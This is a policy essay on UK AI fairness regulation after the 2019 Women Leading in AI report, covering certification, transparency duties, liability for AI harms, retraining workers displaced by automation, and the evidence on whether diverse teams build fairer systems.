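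Government policy has concentrated on the people who check AI systems. The September 2025 roadmap for independent AI assurance announced an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors. This work could lead to professional certification for auditors, but not for the systems they audit. Certifying auditors is a reasonable place to start, because a kite mark awarded by incompetent auditors would be worthless, but it gives an employer no fairness standard to meet. Public bodies can also use the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2023), a workbook that classifies the biases that can enter at each stage of a project, but it is guidance and offers no certification.

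### Telling people that a machine decided

Recommendation 5 applies only to public bodies using AI "for particular purposes", which it does not list. These bodies would have to tell people that a machine had made a decision, how the machine had reached it and what would need to change for a different result.

Suppose the hypothetical employer is a council and it rejects one of the 18 capable women with a career break. The council would tell her that a program had made the decision. It would explain that the program scores applications by their similarity to those of successful past recruits, that she scored 54 and that the pass mark was 60. It would also tell her that she would have scored 62 without the two-year gap in her employment.

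She cannot remove the gap, so the last piece of information will not help her reapply. It does give her grounds for a complaint, which the score alone would not. But any of several changes might have altered the result. If an extra qualification would also have taken her past 60, the council could mention only that, and its explanation would be true but would hide the career-break penalty. A well-drafted duty would require the council to disclose the factors that counted most against her.

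Explaining how the system works can also show that a tool is bad. In her keynote, Gardner described software that supposedly analysed X-rays to recommend treatment for hip fractures. An investigation found that the patient's age and the use of a portable scanner carried much more weight than anything in the image.

Two parts of current UK policy resemble this recommendation. One is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies fill in and publish to show how and why they use an algorithmic tool. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies, such as agencies, that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is recommended, but not required, for the rest of the public sector.

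The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools in pilot or full use that either interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. A tool that only scores cases for an official to decide can therefore be covered. Departments may leave out information they could withhold under freedom of information law, but publishing nothing is expected to be unusual.

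The council in the example would not have to publish a record, though some councils do. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the civil service blog Data in government, mentions a Camden Council tool that finds tenants who are behind with their rent and need support. Police forces are exempt too, and *Response*, the answer from the technology department (DSIT) to a freedom of information request, listed only two police records.

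Enforcement is fairly light even where the standard is mandatory. Departments seeking approval for some higher-risk digital spending must explain how they are meeting it, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), the official guidance, says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection. The larger difference from recommendation 5 is that a record describes the tool, not an individual case. The rejected woman could learn from the record that the council uses a scoring program, but not why she scored 54.

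The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* comes closer to giving her that. Its rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, and they cover private companies as well as public bodies. They apply to decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and involve no meaningful human input. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

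In another respect the Act loosened the law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, to general permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Sex does not count as especially sensitive data, so a hiring tool that disadvantages women could fall under the lighter rules.

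Organisations can also avoid the safeguards by involving a person. If a recruiter reads each application and sometimes disagrees with the tool, the decision is no longer fully automated. If the recruiter approves the whole list in a minute, the decision is probably still fully automated, but the woman would have trouble proving it. Jisc's report of Gardner's keynote calls this a "human in the loophole". The ATRS is stronger here because it covers tools that only assist a decision.

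The Act's list of safeguards does not include telling people what would have changed the outcome. Ministers could add this without a new Act, because they can require further safeguards by regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses. This would be the quickest way to put the most unusual part of recommendation 5 into law, and would extend that part to private employers.

### Gardner's AI Infomark

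These rights are of little use to someone who does not know that AI was involved. In the 2020 article, Gardner presented a solution that Women Leading in AI had called for, an "AI Infomark". The mark would appear on any app, website or document about a government service or decision that used AI, and would direct people to information on how the AI worked and what its risks were. Unlike the kite mark in the 2019 report, it would not show that a system had passed a test.

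Part of her argument was that legislation is slow, lobbyists weaken it and technology overtakes it, so she wanted something quicker. The government had recently abandoned several algorithms, which she took as a sign that it can change its behaviour when the public knows about badly made AI. She expected that if people kept seeing the same symbol, they would start asking questions and departments would take more care. In the Response-ability.tech interview, she said she wanted a simple law requiring the mark wherever an algorithm had contributed to a decision affecting a person.

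People might stop noticing the mark, as they have with cookie notices on websites. That risk is greater in 2026, when a mark on everything AI had touched would appear on a large share of official letters. Restricting it to significant decisions would help. The mark would also make ATRS records easier to find. They are in an online collection that a rejected applicant would have to know about and search, but a symbol on the rejection letter could link her directly to the record.

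### Answering for harm

Recommendation 6 would offer "reduced liability" to companies with a Certificate of Fairness, to foster innovation and competitiveness. It does not specify what form the reduction would take. The government could lower a certified company's fines, cap the compensation it pays, or tell courts to presume that it had taken reasonable care. A reward of this kind may be necessary if the certificate is voluntary, because testing costs money and a company that skipped it could charge less.

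The main objection is that certified systems will still do harm. The woman with the career break loses the same job whether or not the tool has a certificate, and if the certificate reduces her compensation, the company's incentive comes at her expense. The company would also have less reason to look for faults that the certifier missed. The hospital's bed-allocation algorithm might well have earned a certificate, because its developers had worked hard to avoid bias.

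The best reply is to separate punishment from compensation. A regulator could reduce the fine for a certified company that had monitored its system and quickly corrected the fault, while the victim kept her full claim. A company that hid bad results would lose the reduction. This is a smaller reward than a cap on damages, so fewer companies would probably apply for certification, but victims would not bear the cost.

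Insurance could provide a similar incentive without any change to liability. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) says that a sound liability regime helps insurers price the risks of new technology. Insurers could charge the owners of certified systems less if those systems led to fewer claims, and the lack of a discount would suggest to companies that certification had not reduced claims.

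It is also unclear whose liability the certificate would reduce. The developer of a hiring tool would naturally apply for one, but under the Equality Act a rejected candidate would normally bring her claim against the employer. In her keynote, Gardner put responsibility on the organisation that deploys the AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks developers already pass on too much of their responsibility, and reducing their liability further would make that worse.

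Recent work on product liability is mostly moving towards making claims easier. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injury or certain property damage caused by a defective product without proving fault. *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, an article from the technology law society SCL, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, thinks the Act typically covers AI only inside a physical product. A faulty diagnostic program might be covered if it came built into a scanner but not if a hospital downloaded it.

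The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed on 8 October 2026 to remove that distinction. Its *Product liability* page gives a definition of "product" that includes software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. If a defect was exceptionally difficult to prove, the court could presume it existed, and the producer would have to prove otherwise. Online marketplaces could also become liable. The Commission would keep the existing defences, updated for digital products, and its main proposals do not include a new defence for companies with a voluntary certificate.

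These changes would do little for the woman in the hiring example. Product liability covers injury and damage, and the proposals would extend it to lost data and revise the rules on psychiatric harm, but it would not cover a lost job opportunity. She would still have to bring a discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. The changes would help a patient injured by a faulty program much more. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government also promised, in the October 2026 budget, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a cyber breach.

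## Retraining workers and widening entry to AI jobs

Recommendations 7 to 10 are about jobs and skills. Under them, an insurer that bought software to process claims would publish the likely effect on its claims handlers and train some of them to investigate fraud or check the software's decisions. It would pay into the digital skills fund for anyone it couldn't place. If the national skills audit found a shortage of people who can test AI systems, the government would set up courses in testing, and a former claims handler might use the fund to take one. The recommendations don't connect the fund to the courses, but the two make most sense together. In the wording that Best Practice AI printed, the courses would include "data ethics and social responsibility".

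### What the recommendations leave open

The hardest thing to define is when AI has displaced someone, because software rarely takes over a whole job. If it does 60% of the work of ten claims handlers, the insurer may need only four of them, and nobody can say which six lost their jobs to AI. The insurer could also blame the cuts on a fall in business, which an official would find hard to disprove.

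The report doesn't set a rate for the contribution either, which could be a flat sum, a share of the person's salary or the price of a suitable course. It is also unclear whether small firms would have to pay, or whether agency staff would count as part of the workforce.

The report also lacks a way to enforce retraining. An employer that failed to retrain a claims handler would not normally break any of the laws that the proposed AI regulator was meant to enforce. Parliament would have to widen the regulator's powers or give the job to another body.

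### A firm that dismisses nobody

Suppose the insurer has 500 claims handlers. About 50 leave every year, and the company normally replaces them. After installing the software, it stops hiring. Four years later it has 300 claims handlers and has not dismissed anyone, so it owes the fund nothing. A rival that dismissed 20 people and kept 480 might have to pay for all 20.

In the first company's case, the people who lose out are the 200 it would otherwise have hired. They are hard to help because nobody, including them, knows who they are. A reporting duty would reveal the lost hiring only if employers had to publish their hiring and total headcount as well as their redundancies.

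Jobs probably often disappear this way. The Women in Tech Taskforce's *Building a Future Tech Sector That Works for Everyone* (2026) summarises 570 responses to a government call for evidence, and many respondents said that entry-level technology jobs were declining or changing. The respondents chose to take part, so their answers can't show how many jobs have gone.

### Who should pay

The argument for charging employers is that the insurer keeps the savings from automation while the worker bears much of the cost. The insurer also knows first which jobs it plans to automate, and a charge would give it a reason to find people other work. The charge need not be large enough to prevent automation. A one-off payment of £3,000 per person would be about five weeks of a claims handler's salary, but it would not support someone through a long course.

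Some employers may benefit from retraining people even if the law doesn't require it. The Pivoting to Digital Taskforce (2026), a City of London group, cites an estimate that retraining saves an average of £49,025 per employee compared with "firing and hiring". But this comparison only applies to employers that want to hire someone new, and the insurer in the example does not.

The main objection is that the fund would tax the adoption of AI. An insurer that automated its claims handling would pay, but one that moved the same work abroad would not. Nor would a new insurer that started with software and hardly any staff. If the new insurer took enough business from the older one, the older insurer's claims handlers could lose their jobs anyway.

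A tax on adoption would also conflict with the government's economic plans. The government expects AI to provide a £120 billion boost by 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, published by the Learning and Work Institute, says AI could raise productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035 but warns that the workforce lacks the skills to achieve this. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, reports that the institute's researchers want a Skills Tax Credit, which would pay employers to train people. The credit would avoid penalising adoption, but taxpayers would cover some training that companies would have provided anyway, and it would do little for people who had already been laid off.

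### Existing duties and the skills levy

No UK law appears to make employers publish AI's effect on jobs. The closest requirement is that an employer planning at least 20 redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff representatives and notify the government. The notification form has listed new technology as a possible reason for redundancies, but it goes to officials, not the public. An employer that only stops hiring, as the insurer did, does not have to send the form.

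Gender pay gap reporting would be a reasonable model for a broader duty. Since 2017, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish their figures every year. A similar return on AI could list headcount, hiring and redundancies for each type of job, without requiring employers to prove what caused each change. The Pivoting to Digital Taskforce has asked for a public dashboard of the occupations and sectors most exposed to disruption, and these returns could supply some of the data.

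Britain already charges large employers for training. The apprenticeship levy began in 2017 at 0.5% of the part of an employer's annual pay bill above £3 million. The government is turning it into a Growth and Skills Levy that can also pay for some shorter courses. Employers pay the levy whether or not they automate, so nobody has to decide whether AI displaced a particular worker.

But the levy mainly funds training for apprentices and existing staff, whereas the 2019 fund was for people whose employer had no other post for them. A company also owes less levy as it automates. At the 2017 rate, the insurer would pay £60,000 a year on its original pay bill of £15 million, but only £30,000 after cutting 200 posts and reducing its pay bill to £9 million.

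In its *AI Skills Report*, the CBI, which represents employers, wants the levy to fund AI training on a larger scale. For the levy to serve the same purpose as the 2019 fund, the government would have to reserve some of the money for people who had lost their jobs, and perhaps base the charge on something other than pay.

### Why a report on discrimination included jobs

Automation can harm women more than men even if no algorithm treats them differently. At the 2018 conference, Catherine Colebrook linked women's low-skilled jobs with their lower likelihood of retraining. Digital Jersey also mentions Holly Rafique of #techmums, which taught technology skills to mothers, mostly in disadvantaged areas. Retraining could itself disadvantage women if, for example, all the classes were in the evening and many of the women had young children.

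More recent evidence, reported second-hand, is consistent with Colebrook's concern. In a TechRound article, the business founder Brennan Kolar cites an unnamed 2026 study in which women made up 86% of the workers who were both most exposed to displacement by AI and least equipped to adapt.

In a 2020 interview with Response-ability.tech, Allison Gardner called a lack of diversity "one of the fundamental reasons" for algorithmic bias. She thought that regulation should require diverse teams and that funders should refuse grants to applicants who could not show they were combating discrimination. The AI Now Institute's *Discriminating Systems*, published in the same year as the Women Leading in AI report, similarly described bias in AI and discrimination in the AI workforce as parts of the same problem.

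### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

The best experiment on this question gives Gardner's argument only partial support. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's maths scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. Some engineers received data from an unrepresentative sample, and others received better data. The researchers compared the predictions with the real scores of 20,000 people. They also tested whether changing only a candidate's gender changed the prediction.

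Most of the bias came from the data. The researchers found no evidence that women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased programs, although only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. Programs by two men were more likely to make the same errors than programs by a man and a woman, so averaging predictions across genders improved performance. This supports mixed teams without assuming that women are better at noticing unfairness.

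The engineers also worked alone on a problem and data that somebody else had chosen, so the experiment could not test the part of Gardner's argument that concerns those earlier choices. In the hiring-tool example, a developer who had taken a career break might have asked why the employer's measure penalised career breaks.

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, looked at an earlier stage of development. They gave 27 pairs of software students a list of 24 possible features for a bank's loan system and asked them which to build. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member gave the lowest priority to an average of 5.23 features that risked unfairness, compared with 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of the features that promoted fairness, 1.69 compared with 2.21. Their combined score was only slightly higher, 6.92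 compared with 6.50, and the researchers considered the sample unsuitable for testing whether such differences were due to chance. The researchers also decided only after the task to compare pairs by sexual orientation, because that gave two groups of similar size. The title is much more confident than these results justify, and the results provide no evidence about gender.

de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people on AI projects at one software company. The interviewees described diverse teams as a safeguard against bias and gave plausible accounts of how colleagues with different backgrounds spotted problems. The researchers did not measure whether the resulting systems were fairer.

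The evidence that diverse teams reduce bias is too weak to justify a law requiring them. Better data would probably do more to reduce bias, and an audit tests a system regardless of who built it. There is still a case for bringing more women into AI, whether or not they write fairer code, because these jobs are influential and women should have an equal chance of getting them. Ivana Bartoletti says in the TechRound article that "representation without power is theatre", and she wants women at the top of organisations, where they can decide what AI is for.

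### Training policy since 2019

The government's largest AI training scheme is much bigger than anything in the 2019 recommendations, but most of the training is short. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) sets a target of training 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, up from an earlier target of 7.5 million. They are to include 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms, according to *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026), an entry in an OECD policy database, and the scheme has 23 technology companies as partners. McCann (2026) reports in *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers* that the free online courses last from 20 minutes to nine hours and include responsible AI use. A nine-hour course might help an insurance claims handler use new software, but it would not prepare her for a different occupation.

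In June 2026 the government also launched a £200 million fund to help businesses with AI skills and adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). This is public money, unlike the employer contributions proposed in 2019.

The nearest thing to the national skills audit is a study by Skills England, the government's skills agency, which used six workshops, a policy roundtable and other research to examine AI skills gaps in ten sectors. techUK's *Three new tools announced to help businesses develop AI skills* describes the agency's framework of the skills that different jobs need, including "responsible AI", and its checklist for employers. techUK says many small firms struggle even to define the AI skills they need. An audit that relied on asking employers would therefore miss some of the need. It would also soon go out of date.

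Schemes to bring women into technology are much smaller than the general training programme. In 2019 the government promised £13.5 million for conversion degrees and funding for 1,000 scholarships for underrepresented groups, according to the innovation charity Nesta. Telecompaper's *Lancaster University support TechFirst Women's Programme* reports that the current programme aims to help 300 women into paid technology jobs by March 2027. Four AI training projects in Barnsley will share just over £800,000 and train women returning to work, among others, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

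### The Women in Tech Taskforce

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, set up the Women in Tech Taskforce in December 2025 with 14 experts and industry leaders. Its call for evidence ran from 11 March to 23 April 2026. About 95% of respondents were women. Nearly three quarters said that changes in technology were already affecting who applied for or succeeded in technology jobs. Respondents complained of unequal access to training, hostile workplaces and poor support after career breaks.

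When asked what had helped, 51% of those who answered mentioned accessible training and career support, and 44% mentioned mentors, sponsors or role models. They rated one-off awareness campaigns and diversity pledges less highly. Four in five thought support at school was especially important. Girls do better than boys in GCSE computer science, but only one in five A-level entrants in the subject is a girl.

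These answers support the tenth recommendation's emphasis on young women, but they also suggest that encouragement alone won't be enough. Gardner made this objection in the 2020 interview, saying that women "don't need fixing" or encouraging, and that the better question was why they were being forced out of technology. Recruiting women will have little lasting effect if they soon leave.

On 1 July 2026 an MP asked Kendall whether companies should have quotas for women. In the exchange, reproduced by Westminster Brief, she did not take up the idea and said that showing women's results was the most effective way to get change. She had just announced a programme for girls aged 12 and 13, and work placements of at least six months for women. Later that month she left the government, and her department faced closure (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the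 axe*). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published the next major policy paper in this area, the *Digital and Technologies Jobs Plan* (2026), on 21 October. The plan aims to open more routes into digital jobs, especially for young people.

### Gardner's call for an AI profession

In 2025 Gardner wrote a foreword to a report on women in technology by BCS, the professional body for computing. She noted that only one in five IT specialists was a woman, a proportion that had barely changed in a decade, and repeated her argument that diverse teams build fairer systems. She called for a professional framework for AI that would value "ethics, transparency, and inclusion as highly as technical skill", and said it had to be inclusive from the start.

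The foreword doesn't explain how the framework would work. It might set standards of training and conduct, as professional bodies do for engineers, and perhaps let those bodies expel members who break the rules. This would extend the 2019 idea of teaching data ethics beyond education into working life. It would not require employers to report on jobs or pay for retraining.

Entry requirements would largely determine whether the profession was inclusive. Respondents to the taskforce described career changers, self-taught people and women returning to work as a growing source of talent. Requiring a computing degree would exclude many of them, so the framework would need to let people qualify by demonstrating their skills.
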